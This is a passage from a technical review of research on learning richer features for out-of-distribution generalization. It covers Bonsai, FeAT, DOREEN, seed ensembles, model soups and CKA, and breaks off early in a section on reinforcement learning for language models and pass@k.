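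Keeping the features from every round, as Bonsai does, also matters. Some earlier methods train on a network's mistakes and use only the result, assuming that the second-easiest feature is the right one. One of these, PI, scored 70.9% on ColoredMNIST. In a version where shape is the better predictor in training, PI scored 51.0%, while the six OOD objectives with frozen Bonsai features scored between 71.9% and 84.0%.

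### FeAT

Bonsai trains each network from scratch and then needs another training run to merge them. FeAT keeps one feature extractor $\varphi$ throughout. The first round is ordinary ERM. After each round $i$, Chen and colleagues store the classifier $w_i$ and split the training data in two. The retention set $\mathcal{D}_i^r$ holds the examples the network got right, and the augmentation set $\mathcal{D}_i^a$ holds those it got wrong. In round $k$, they attach a new classifier $w_k$ with random weights to the same extractor and minimize

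$$\max_{0\le i<k}\ \ell_{\mathcal{D}_i^a}(w_k\circ\varphi)\;+\;\lambda\sum_{1\le i<k}\ell_{\mathcal{D}_i^r}(w_i\circ\varphi)$$

where $\ell_{\mathcal{D}}$ is the average loss on the set $\mathcal{D}$, and $\mathcal{D}_0^a$ is the whole training set.

The maximum trains the network to learn features that work on the examples it got wrong. The sum, weighted by $\lambda$, protects the old features. Each retention set is paired with the stored classifier from its own round. A new classifier could get the old examples right by using different features, but the stored one works only if the extractor still produces the features that classifier learned to use.

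Training ends when a round's accuracy on the training data falls below a threshold. The algorithm then discards that round and averages the stored classifiers to get the final one.

By round $k$, each step has to process $2k-1$ sets, which takes too much memory for large networks. Chen and colleagues therefore use a lighter version in all their experiments, which keeps only the latest augmentation set, retention set and classifier. On Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals, this version took 101 minutes, compared with 56 for ERM and 215 for Bonsai.

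Dropping the older sets is risky because color points to the wrong label in every image of ColoredMNIST's first augmentation set, so a classifier could get them all right by reversing the color rule. The full formula prevents this by including the whole training set in the maximum, but the published pseudocode for the lighter version leaves that set out. However, the networks evidently didn't learn the reversed rule, since it would be right on only 15% of the training images and they scored 71.9% after the second round.

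The lighter version also needs a different stopping rule. On ColoredMNIST, Chen and colleagues stop when the accuracies on the training data and the retention set sum to less than 130%.

### ColoredMNIST, round by round

Chen and colleagues tested FeAT on the standard ColoredMNIST and on a variant in which shape is the better guide. In the variant, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time, and color agrees 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. They let training continue past the stopping point to see what would happen:

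| | Training data | Retention set | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, round 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% |
| Standard, round 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% |
| Standard, round 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% |
| Variant, round 1 | 88.6% | – | 73.5% |
| Variant, round 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 17.3% |
| Variant, round 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 85.4% |
| Variant, round 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 12.5% |

In the standard version, the network classifies images by color after round one. Training it on its mistakes in round two makes it switch to shape, which raises test accuracy from 11.1% to 70.6%. Its mistakes are now mostly images whose labels the dataset's designers flipped at random. For those images, shape gives the wrong label and color usually gives the right one, so the third round makes the network use color again.

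The fall in retention accuracy to 43.8% shows that the extractor no longer supplies shape in the form that the stored classifier was trained on. Shape may still be present in the representation, because the feature may have changed sign or moved to other neurons. Fitting a new linear probe after the third round could show whether it is.

The variant goes through the same cycle in reverse. The network relies mainly on shape after round one, on color after round two, and on shape again after round three. It does much better after round three than after round one (85.4% against 73.5%), so the round spent on color was worthwhile. But stopping after round two would have left a network far worse than plain ERM.

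The stopping rule picks the right round in both versions, but narrowly. After round three, the two accuracies sum to 128.7% in the standard version, where the round should be discarded, and 134.1% in the variant, where it is the best round. A threshold of 125% would have kept the harmful round, and one of 135% would have discarded the useful one. Chen and colleagues explain their choice of 130% only as a compromise between 80% training accuracy and 50% retention accuracy. It's hard to see how to set this number for a new dataset without looking at test results.

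To compare the features themselves, Chen and colleagues froze them and trained a last layer with IRMv1. These are the test accuracies, with the standard deviation over ten runs:

| Frozen features from | Standard | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 59.8% ± 4.5 | 73.8% ± 0.6 |
| Bonsai | 70.3% ± 0.7 | 76.7% ± 4.1 |
| FeAT | 70.6% ± 0.7 | 82.3% ± 1.8 |

Both methods clearly beat ERM on the standard version and come close to the 72.0% that Chen and colleagues give as the ideal. On the variant, FeAT does better than Bonsai, whose results vary a lot between runs.

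The gains are smaller compared with the usual practice of letting IRMv1 change the ERM features. That approach scored 67.3% on the standard version and 76.9% on the variant. The gains also depend on the objective. With VREx on the variant, FeAT's frozen features scored 84.7%, compared with 83.5% for unfrozen ERM features, a difference within the variation between runs. With CLOvE on the standard version, ERM, Bonsai and FeAT features all scored just under 66%.

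### Results on real datasets

Chen and colleagues also tested FeAT on six datasets from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts. The six are Camelyon17, CivilComments, FMoW, iWildCam (animals photographed by automatic cameras), Amazon (product reviews by customers not in the training data) and RxRx1 (microscope images of cells). The first three columns show the results with ordinary ERM training in the final stage. The last two show the results after the researchers refitted the last layer using data from outside the training distribution, as in deep feature reweighting.

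| | ERM | Bonsai | FeAT | ERM, refitted | FeAT, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 74.3 ± 6.0 | 74.0 ± 5.3 | 77.8 ± 2.5 | 95.1 ± 2.0 | 95.3 ± 0.2 |
| CivilComments (worst group) | 55.5 ± 1.8 | 63.3 ± 3.5 | 68.1 ± 2.3 | 77.3 ± 0.5 | 77.3 ± 0.6 |
| FMoW (worst region) | 33.6 ± 1.0 | 31.9 ± 0.5 | 33.1 ± 0.8 | 42.0 ± 1.9 | 43.5 ± 1.3 |
| iWildCam (F1 score averaged over species) | 28.2 ± 0.8 | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 28.5 ± 0.7 | 23.2 ± 0.2 | 23.5 ± 0.5 |
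| Amazon (customer at the 10th percentile) | 51.1 ± 0.6 | 48.6 ± 0.6 | 52.9 ± 0.6 | 48.0 ± 0.0 | 49.3 ± 0.0 |
| RxRx1 (accuracy) | 30.2 ± 0.1 | 24.2 ± 0.4 | 30.7 ± 0.4 | – | – |

FeAT's gain over ERM is large and clear on CivilComments, at 12.6 points, and small on Amazon. On FMoW and iWildCam, any difference is within the variation between runs, even with OOD objectives in the final stage. With IRMv1, for instance, FeAT leads by 0.6 points on FMoW and 0.9 on iWildCam. On Camelyon17, FeAT leads by 2.3 to 4.3 points across all five final-stage objectives, but the ERM results vary by 6 points or more between runs. Bonsai scores lower than ERM on four of the six datasets, though the gap on Camelyon17 is only 0.3 points.

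The refitted scores are the most direct test of whether FeAT's features are richer, and they hardly differ from ERM's. On CivilComments they are the same to one decimal place. FeAT's large gain there therefore probably comes from better use of features that both networks have, rather than from features that ERM lacked, since training on misclassified comments discourages the network from treating any mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. GroupDRO, an OOD objective, has much the same effect. It raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy to 69.5%, slightly above FeAT's 68.1%, and FeAT with GroupDRO reached 71.3%.

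On FMoW, the refitted score is 1.6 points higher with FeAT, but this difference is also within the variation between runs. The refitted scores for iWildCam and Amazon are less reliable because the usual fitting procedure didn't converge on either dataset, and its replacement gave lower scores than the networks had before refitting. Neither procedure converged on RxRx1.

The retention weight $\lambda$ also varies by a factor of 1,000 between datasets. Using OOD validation data, Chen and colleagues chose 0.01 for Camelyon17 and CivilComments, 1 for FMoW and 10 for RxRx1. At 0.01, the retention term has little influence, so FeAT trains mostly on the augmentation set.

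### Two sets of results for Camelyon17

Bonsai beat plain ERM on Camelyon17 in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, but not when Chen and colleagues reran the comparison. Zhang and colleagues trained for two rounds, froze the merged features and used ERM to train the last layer. Accuracy at the new hospital was 78.6%, compared with 70.2% for plain ERM. In the rerun, Bonsai scored 74.0% and ERM 74.3%.

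Both teams used the same type of network, a DenseNet-121, but they trained it differently:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training per round | 10 passes through the data, about 95,000 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight decay | 0.01, reduced to 0.000001 for merging | none |
| Repeated runs | 5 | 10 |
| Bonsai, then ERM | 78.6% ± 2.6 | 74.0% ± 5.3 |

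The amount of training may be the most important difference. Chen and colleagues describe their two rounds as roughly ten passes through the data in total, but 10,000 batches of 32 images amount to only about one pass. Their Bonsai networks may therefore have had too little training to discover much. However, they report that longer training in the merging step led to overfitting and lower accuracy. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since the results vary a lot between runs.

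Bonsai is also sensitive to other settings. When Zhang and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 for the merging step, the merged network reproduced the earlier networks' predictions on validation data with 94.9% accuracy, down from 97.4%. Test accuracy fell to 75.5%, and its standard deviation rose from 2.6 to 7.4 points. This fits Zhang and Bottou's finding that weight decay can make a network drop features that another task needs. Training the merged features further with ERM, instead of freezing them, also lowered accuracy, from 78.6% to 74.7%.

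A third round lowered accuracy from 78.6% to 73.3%. On their own, the networks from the three rounds scored 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8%, so the third had learned poorer features, which the merging step had to fit into a representation of the same size as before. The merged features from the first two networks did better than either network alone, so those two complement each other.

With frozen features from two rounds, the choice of final objective made little difference. ERM scored 78.6%, IRMv1 79.1% and VREx 79.5%, so the OOD objectives were largely unnecessary. The better features also made these objectives easier to tune, because accuracy changed smoothly with the strength of the penalty, whereas after ERM pre-training it varied unpredictably.

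ERM's features on Camelyon17 may be richer than Zhang and colleagues conclude. They got only about 70% accuracy when they trained a new last layer on those features, but they used only images from the training hospitals. Chen and colleagues got 95.1% from ERM features by fitting on a random mix of images from the old and new hospitals. Easier images from the old hospitals may have raised that score, but it still suggests that the main problem on Camelyon17 is finding the right weights without data from the new hospital. Bonsai may help because its features make good weights easier to find, even if few of the features are new.

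### When mistakes are a poor guide

Training on a network's mistakes works best when they come from relying on a spurious feature, but some mistakes come from wrong labels. In the ColoredMNIST variant, 10% of the labels are deliberately flipped, so a network that recognizes digits perfectly disagrees with the label on exactly those images. They then form the augmentation set, and the features that help predict their labels are the wrong ones to learn. This is why the second round lowered test accuracy from 73.5% to 17.3%. Neither algorithm can distinguish a mislabeled image from an informative exception, and both give a small group of mislabeled images as much weight as a large group of correctly labeled ones.

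The opposite problem is that a network may make no mistakes. If color matched the label in every training image, the next round would have no exceptions to learn from. A spurious feature can work perfectly in every training environment and fail elsewhere. This limits Zhang and colleagues' argument that further rounds are unnecessary if the first network makes no errors on either the training or validation data, because they reason that its features then work in every training environment. A large network can also leave the augmentation set empty by memorizing the exceptions.

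In *Rich Feature Learning via Diversification*, Leng, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove that FeAT can't add features in such cases. They count an example as wrong if its loss exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If the average loss over $n$ examples is at most $\theta/n$, the total is at most $\theta$, so no example's loss can exceed $\theta$. The augmentation set is then empty, and FeAT's loss is $(1+\lambda)$ times the ERM loss. This condition is strict. With 50,000 images and $\theta=0.69$, the average loss would have to be below 0.000014. But the conclusion holds whenever the augmentation set is empty, whatever the average loss.

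*Rich Feature Learning via Diversification* tested this on a version of ColoredMNIST in which color always matches the label in training and shape matches it 90% of the time. Bonsai couldn't run because its group of misclassified images was empty. The supplement explains that no OOD objective could find shape from the training data alone, so the researchers also trained the last layer on data from the test distribution. Even then, VREx scored 49.0% with frozen ERM features and 49.7% with FeAT features, no better than guessing.

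Leng and colleagues' alternative, DOREEN, trains two networks side by side without relying on mistakes, penalizes features that are too similar across the two, and joins the features at the end. This raised the score to 56.7%, still far below the 90% possible using shape. The improvement shows that a network can find something useful even when the training data contain no exceptions to the color rule.

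DOREEN also did somewhat better than FeAT on three WILDS datasets. With a refitted last layer, it scored 96.9% on Camelyon17 against FeAT's 95.3%, and 45.1% on FMoW against 43.5%. The FMoW difference is within the variation between runs. Leng and colleagues took the scores for the older methods from the FeAT paper but miscopied one for FMoW. They list FeAT with VREx at 33.2%, which is Bonsai's score, instead of 34.0%. Correcting this reduces DOREEN's lead from 1.5 points to 0.6.

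The same researchers used the Vendi score to estimate how many effectively different features a representation has. On the standard ColoredMNIST, Bonsai and FeAT both scored well above ERM. During 1,000 epochs of ERM, the score rose briefly and then declined, and OOD accuracy followed a similar path. This supports the idea that ERM loses features over time. But a high score doesn't mean the features are useful, because a network with random weights scores close to the maximum.

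When color always matched the label, FeAT's features were hardly more varied than ERM's, as expected if it had no mistakes to learn from.

It is unclear whether training in rounds helps with language models. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) tried several ways of making networks learn different features. In one image experiment, which restricted how the weights could change from round to round, the middle layers of networks from later rounds carried much more information about CIFAR photographs than those of networks from early rounds. But in a separate test of transfer to new data, combining networks trained this way was no better than combining networks that differed only by chance. For language models, Yunis gave extra weight to incorrect predictions, which is close to what Bonsai and FeAT do. On text from a new distribution, the resulting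 ensembles weren't significantly better than ensembles of ordinarily trained models.

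## Can separate training runs be combined into a richer set of features?

Bonsai and FeAT use a network's mistakes to steer the next round of training. A simpler approach is to train the same network several times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and then join the features. The seed sets the initial weights, the order of the training images and their random crops. Chance partly determines which redundant features a network drops, so several runs together may keep more features than any single run. This works even if the networks make no mistakes on the training data, and the runs can happen in parallel.

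### Joining networks that differ only by seed

Zhang and Bottou separately trained up to ten ResNet-50s on ImageNet and concatenated their final features. They fitted a linear classifier to the combined features on other datasets, including iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plant and animal species. For comparison, they trained single networks with wider layers, as well as four ResNet-50s connected from the start and trained as one network.

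| | Parameters | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
| One network, twice as wide | 94 million | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% |
| One network, four times as wide | 375 million | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained as one | 94 million | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four ResNet-50s trained separately | 94 million | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
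| Ten ResNet-50s trained separately | 235 million | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The four separately trained networks and the 375-million-parameter network perform almost equally well on ImageNet but differ by 8 points on iNaturalist. Both give the classifier 8,192 features, so the number of features doesn't explain the difference. The result is consistent with Zhang and Bottou's theorem that features adding almost nothing on the training distribution can be valuable on another.

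iNaturalist is a new task with its own labels, though, and not the old task in a new environment. The result shows that the joined features contain more that a new classifier can use. It doesn't show that a classifier fitted only to the original data would use them well.

### Why training the joined network as one does worse

The four ResNet-50s trained as one network scored almost 5 points lower on iNaturalist than the four trained separately, despite having the same structure. To find out why, Zhang and Bottou fitted a linear classifier to each part separately. One part reached 74.3% accuracy on ImageNet's training images and the others reached 9.3%, 1.0% and 0.4%, so the network relied almost entirely on one part.

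Gradient starvation would explain this. The four parts share one prediction, so once one part makes that prediction confident, the others receive little gradient to learn from. A separately trained network has its own loss, so it must learn enough to do the whole task.

Joint training doesn't always fail in this way. With SimSiam, a method that learns from images without labels, four small networks trained together on CIFAR-10 scored 64.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 63.1% for four trained separately. With two networks, separate training scored higher, 59.4% to 55.7%.

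Fine-tuning a joined network as a whole has a similar drawback. Zhang and Bottou's remedy is two-stage fine-tuning. They fine-tune each network separately on the new task, freeze the networks, join their features and fit a single last layer. On iNaturalist, the results were:

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Two-stage fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 64.2% | – |
| One network, four times as wide | 67.0% | – |
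| Four ResNet-50s, joined | 64.5% | 68.4% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, joined | 64.4% | 69.1% |

Joining ten networks brought almost no benefit with ordinary fine-tuning. In the two-stage method, Zhang and Bottou set the last layer to the average of the separate classifiers, then train it for only one epoch at a very low learning rate. They report that ordinary ensembles, which average the predictions of the fine-tuned networks, did almost as well.

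The four joined networks' lead over the widest network also shrinks, from 8 points with a linear probe to 1.4 after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a large labeled dataset can evidently make up for most of what the wide network's final features lacked.

### Larger networks and more data

Zhang and Bottou's largest test used SEER networks, which other researchers had trained on a billion unlabeled Instagram images. These networks differ in size as well as seed. Three of them joined together, with 1.06 billion parameters in total, scored 47.2% on iNaturalist by linear probe, compared with 46.9% for a single network with 1.27 billion. On CIFAR-100, the joined networks scored 77.3% and the single network 74.9%. The gain on iNaturalist was much smaller than it had been for networks trained on ImageNet.

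After two-stage fine-tuning on ImageNet, four joined SEER networks with 2.3 billion parameters in total reached 85.5% accuracy. The largest SEER network, with 10 billion parameters, reached 85.8%. Training several medium-sized networks is also easier than training one huge one. The approach also worked for vision transformers, with a joined pair beating a larger single network by about 1 point on ImageNet.

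### Joining, distilling and Bonsai compared

A joined representation grows with every network added. To avoid this, Zhang and Bottou also distilled the networks into a single network of the original size, which is how Bonsai merges its networks.

They compared all three methods on Camelyon17, the tissue images from five hospitals. These are the accuracies at the new hospital, with the standard deviation over five runs, when ERM trained the last layer:

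| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One network | 70.2% ± 8.7 |
| 2 joined | 74.2% ± 8.1 |
| 5 joined | 75.1% ± 2.8 |
| 20 joined | 76.4% ± 0.9 |
| 2 distilled | 66.7% ± 4.2 |
| 5 distilled | 69.9% ± 6.3 |
| 20 distilled | 73.1% ± 2.7 |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 78.6% ± 2.6 |

Joining 20 networks made the results much more consistent. It also raised the average by 6 points, but single networks vary so much that five runs are too few to measure this gain precisely. Most of the increase came from the first few networks. Bonsai did best with only two rounds, which suggests that training on mistakes finds useful features faster than changing the seed. That ranking is uncertain, however, because Bonsai scored lower in Chen and colleagues' rerun.

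Distilling worked poorly on Camelyon17 but well in the bird test with one labeled photograph per species. There, a linear classifier reached 63.4% accuracy with features from one network, 67.0% with the features of five networks joined together, and 71.0% with the five distilled into one. A smaller representation may help when there are so few labeled examples. On iNaturalist, a distilled network was no better than an ordinary one after fine-tuning.

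The methods also differ in cost:

| | Training | Use |
|---|---|---|
| $n$ networks, joined | $n$ full runs, possibly in parallel | $n$ networks |
| $n$ networks, distilled | $n$ full runs, then a merging run | 1 network |
| Bonsai, two rounds | 2 runs in sequence, then a merging run | 1 network |
| Two-stage fine-tuning | $n$ full runs, $n$ fine-tuning runs, then a brief fit of the last layer | $n$ networks |

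The merging run can take a lot of compute. On ImageNet, each network trained for 90 epochs and the merging run took 270. Training and distilling five networks therefore took 720 epochs, eight times as many as training one, plus the compute for the five networks' predictions.

### Several networks for the price of one

Yang and colleagues reduced the training cost by splitting a fixed amount of training among several networks. They trained one ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 450,000 steps and compared it with groups of ResNet-50s that shared 400,000 steps:

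| | Steps per network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 network | 450,000 | 78.4% | 33.7% | 71.0% |
| 2 joined | 200,000 | 78.5% | 40.4% | 74.2% |
| 4 joined | 100,000 | 78.3% | 42.9% | 76.8% |
| 5 joined | 80,000 | 77.8% | 46.2% | 77.1% |

The paper's abstract reports a 9% improvement in transfer accuracy, which matches the 9.2-point gain on iNaturalist with four networks. With five networks, the gain was 12.5 points. The pre-training takes no more compute, but each prediction does, because it requires running four or five networks.

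Yang and colleagues don't report how a single network does after 100,000 steps, a comparison that would help explain the gain. If long training discards features, stopping early might improve transfer by itself. Their single network did better on ImageNet than Zhang and Bottou's ResNet-50 (78.4% against 75.6%) but worse on iNaturalist (33.7% against 37.9%). That would fit this explanation, although the teams also used different optimizers.

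Another option that takes little compute is to join copies of a network saved during one long run, as Zhang and Bottou did in their bird experiment. Their five copies took as many epochs in total as five separate networks. In the one-photograph test, the copies scored 72.6% against the separate networks' 67.0% with a linear classifier, but 73.7% against 76.2% with a classifier that compares only the directions of the feature vectors.

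### Averaging the weights

Weight averaging combines several networks into one of the original size without distillation. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, start from one pre-trained network with weights $\theta_0$ and fine-tune it $k$ times with different settings. They then average the resulting weights $\theta_i$, number by number:

$$f_{\text{soup}}(x)=f\Big(x;\ \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\Big)\qquad\text{whereas}\qquad f_{\text{ensemble}}(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}f(x;\theta_i)$$

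For each prediction, the soup runs one network and the ensemble runs $k$. To make a "greedy" soup, researchers rank the networks by accuracy on held-out data and go down the list, keeping each one only if adding it to the average doesn't lower the averaged network's accuracy on that data.

Runs need a shared starting point if their weights are to be averaged, because different networks can store the same feature in different places. Suppose one network's first neuron detects horns and its second detects hooves, while another network has the reverse. Averaging their weights gives two identical neurons, each half a horn detector and half a hoof detector, so the resulting network can no longer distinguish horns from hooves. Fine-tuning from the same pre-trained weights usually keeps the neurons in corresponding positions, though a high learning rate can move the networks too far apart for averaging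 to work.

In a related result, Yunis found that networks that average well share the strongest directions in their weight matrices, and that these directions settle early in training. Networks started from separate runs didn't share those directions and didn't average well, even when they saw the later data in the same order. Yunis suggests that averaging preserves the shared directions and largely cancels the rest. If so, averaging does almost the opposite of joining, which keeps whatever differs between the networks.

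Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model on ImageNet 72 times. They then tested the results on ImageNet and on five shifted versions of it:

| | ImageNet | Average of five shifted test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of all 72 | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble of all 72 | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The soups gained 3 to 4 points on the shifted images, about as much as the ensemble, and needed a fraction of the compute to run. With ViT-G, a much larger network, a greedy soup raised accuracy on shifted images by only 0.3 points, from 84.7% to 85.0%.

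*Diverse Weight Averaging* explains such gains mainly through variation between runs. For $M$ networks whose weights are close together, *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) shows that the expected error on a new distribution is roughly

$$\text{bias}^2+\frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance}+\frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

plus a term that grows as the weights move apart. The bias is the error that remains in the runs' average prediction, the variance is how much individual runs differ from that average, and the covariance is how far they deviate in the same direction. Averaging reduces the variance part but leaves the bias as it was. A feature that every run lacks will still be missing. A feature that only one run learned remains in the average, but at about $1/M$ of its strength.

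In theory, a soup also can't give a later linear classifier more than joining can. When the runs' weights are close, each feature of the soup is approximately the average of that feature across the $M$ runs. A linear classifier on the joined features could compute the same average by weighting each copy by $1/M$, or learn better weights with enough data.

Part of the soup's robustness may come from staying near the pre-trained network. If $k$ fine-tuning runs moved the weights equally far in perpendicular directions, their average would be $1/\sqrt{k}$ as far from the pre-trained weights as each run. Real runs aren't that independent, but averaging them should still undo some of the damage from fine-tuning, as WiSE-FT does by averaging fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

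An average can also be right when every network in it is wrong. Lin, Tan and colleagues report many such cases for WiSE-FT in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*. A simple example with averaged predictions shows how this can happen. Suppose one network gives a picture of a cow 40% for cow, 50% for camel and 10% for dog, while another gives it 40%, 10% and 50%. Both are wrong, but their average is 40% for cow and 30% for each of the others. Neither network had to learn anything new about cows, because their spurious features pointed to different wrong answers and averaging weakened the effect of each.

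### Does deliberate diversity beat random seeds?

Networks that differ only by seed are very similar by the usual measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold two networks' features for the same images, with one row per image and each feature's mean subtracted. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The value is 1 for representations that match up to rotation and scale, and 0 for unrelated ones. For five ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds, *Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) reports an average of 0.955. A training term that rewards diversity lowered this to 0.479.

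Joining the networks can still help when CKA is this high, because strong features dominate the measure. Suppose two networks share one feature, and each also has a feature that the other lacks. If all the features are independent and the shared one has ten times the variance of each of the others, CKA is 0.99. Yet a new task could need the unshared features.

DOREEN, the method from Leng and colleagues, uses a penalty to keep its two networks' features different. It measures how similar each pair of features is on a small set of training examples, puts these similarities in a matrix and penalizes a small determinant. For two features with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1-s^2$, so it is 1 if they are completely dissimilar and 0 if they are identical. The penalty also discourages similar features within the same network. Computing the determinant takes time proportional to the cube of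 the number of features.

Leng and colleagues compared DOREEN with other ways of using about the same number of features on three versions of ColoredMNIST, with VREx training the last layer:

| | Standard | Shape predicts better | Color always matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two networks, different seeds | 65.4% | 82.5% | 51.5% |
| Two networks, weights averaged | 59.0% | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| One larger network with a diversity penalty | 68.8% | 85.1% | 55.3% |
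| DOREEN | 69.6% | 85.8% | 56.7% |

DOREEN beat random seeds by 3 to 5 points, but a single network with a similar penalty did almost as well, so most of the gain seems to come from the penalty rather than from having separate networks. The 56.7% is also the best result from a search in which Leng and colleagues scored penalty settings on OOD data. The other settings gave at least 54.2%, still above the result for random seeds.

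Yunis tested deliberate diversity with larger networks. Restricting how the weights could change had brought no gain over different seeds, probably because the networks learned much the same features in a different arrangement. By CKA, they were about as similar as networks with different seeds. Yunis then added CKA itself to the training loss, so that each new network paid a penalty for resembling a randomly chosen earlier one. After training on small versions of ImageNet's pictures, linear probes on CIFAR-100 gave:

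| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-18, four times as wide | 25.1% |
| ResNet-18s with different seeds, joined | 29.8% |
| ResNet-18s with the CKA penalty, joined | 35.7% |

The penalty added 6 points, more than random seeds had gained over the wide network. But none of Yunis's methods clearly beat random seeds in language modeling. Yunis trained models on simple stories and tested how well ensembles of six predicted text from Simple English Wikipedia. Random seeds gave a loss of 7.68 (lower is better). Five versions of the CKA penalty scored between 7.69 and 7.72. Seven methods that either rewarded different predictions or gave more weight to tokens that earlier models had predicted poorly scored between 7.65 and 7.69. Repeated runs typically differed by 0.02 or 0.03.

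According to Yunis, the language models satisfied the CKA penalty without changing what they did. Their representations became less alike, but the gradients of their prediction loss stayed as similar as before. In the image networks, the gradients became less alike too. Yunis argues that language modeling uses more of a network's capacity, which leaves less room for a truly different solution.

The language test may also have been too hard to reveal a difference. A loss of 7.68 means the models gave the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 2,000, so they had learned little that applied to Wikipedia. The ensemble with random seeds did beat a single model three times as wide on Wikipedia, though it did slightly worse on the stories. This is the only result in the thesis that supports the abstract's claim that the benefits extend to language modeling.

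Yunis cites work arguing that an ensemble's OOD performance mostly follows from its performance on the training distribution, rather than from the diversity of its members. But Zhang and Bottou's joined features transferred much better than those of a wide network with the same ImageNet accuracy, so performance on the training distribution can't explain the difference. The argument may apply more to ensembles that only average predictions, since these have no new classifier to pick out the features that one run learned and another missed.

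Diversity also doesn't determine which features a model should rely on. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* examined methods that train several classifiers to agree on the training data but disagree on unlabeled images from a new distribution. On Waterbirds and Office-Home, accuracy fell by up to 20 points when the best learning algorithm was replaced with the second-best, for example by changing the network's architecture or pre-training. Adding more classifiers didn't fix this. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) encourages disagreement on difficult training examples instead, so it doesn't need unlabeled images, and applies this method to ImageNet. Some of those examples may be difficult because they are mislabeled, which is also a weakness of Bonsai and FeAT.

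## Can reinforcement learning teach a language model what pre-training missed?

After pre-training a language model on text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for correct answers. Researchers also disagree about whether RL teaches new abilities or only makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. Experiments from 2026 suggest that the answer depends on what the model can do before RL. RL can make an existing solution more reliable and can sometimes combine existing skills into a new one, but there is little evidence that it supplies a basic skill the model lacks.

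In these studies, the base model is the model just before RL. It has always been pre-trained on text, and in some studies it has also had supervised fine-tuning.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

For mathematics and programming, a computer can check the final answer or run tests on the code. The reward is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails, so researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Most of the studies here use a version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a score:

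$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is right, it scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38.

If all eight attempts are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every score is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, fewer than 1% of groups of eight will contain a correct answer. Bonsai and FeAT can learn from examples a network gets wrong because each example comes with the right label, whereas RL only marks the model's answers as wrong. The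 model may still solve the problem later if training on easier ones improves it enough.

### What pass@k measures

The usual test of whether RL has added an ability is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Researchers average this over many problems. They use pass@1 to measure how reliable a model is, and pass@k with a large $k$ to estimate which problems it can solve at all.

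RL can raise one and lower the other. Suppose a test has only two problems:

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance of success per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance of success per attempt | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 16% | 45% |
| Average pass@100 | 93% | 55% |

After RL, the model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but its chance of solving B within 100 attempts falls from 87% to 10%. The base model is ahead from seven attempts onward.

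The base model can overtake the RL-trained model at large $k$ only if RL makes the model worse at some problems, since pass@k would otherwise rise for every $k$. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) therefore treats such a crossover as a sign of how training has shifted probability between problems, not as an absolute limit on what the base model can become.

Pass@k measures a model's behavior, not its internal features. A model might have every feature it needs and still fail to combine them in a thousand attempts. The RL studies described here evaluate models by their outputs, whereas the crosscoder comparisons of models before and after chat training examine internal features. The link between the RL studies and the image experiments is therefore an analogy.

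### One experiment with three outcomes

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) controlled which skills three small language models had before RL. The task uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. For example, applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem chains two to four operations and includes both F and G.

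The models first learned from worked examples, which covered different skills in different versions. Then every version went through the same RL on chained problems. These are the pass@64 scores before and after RL:

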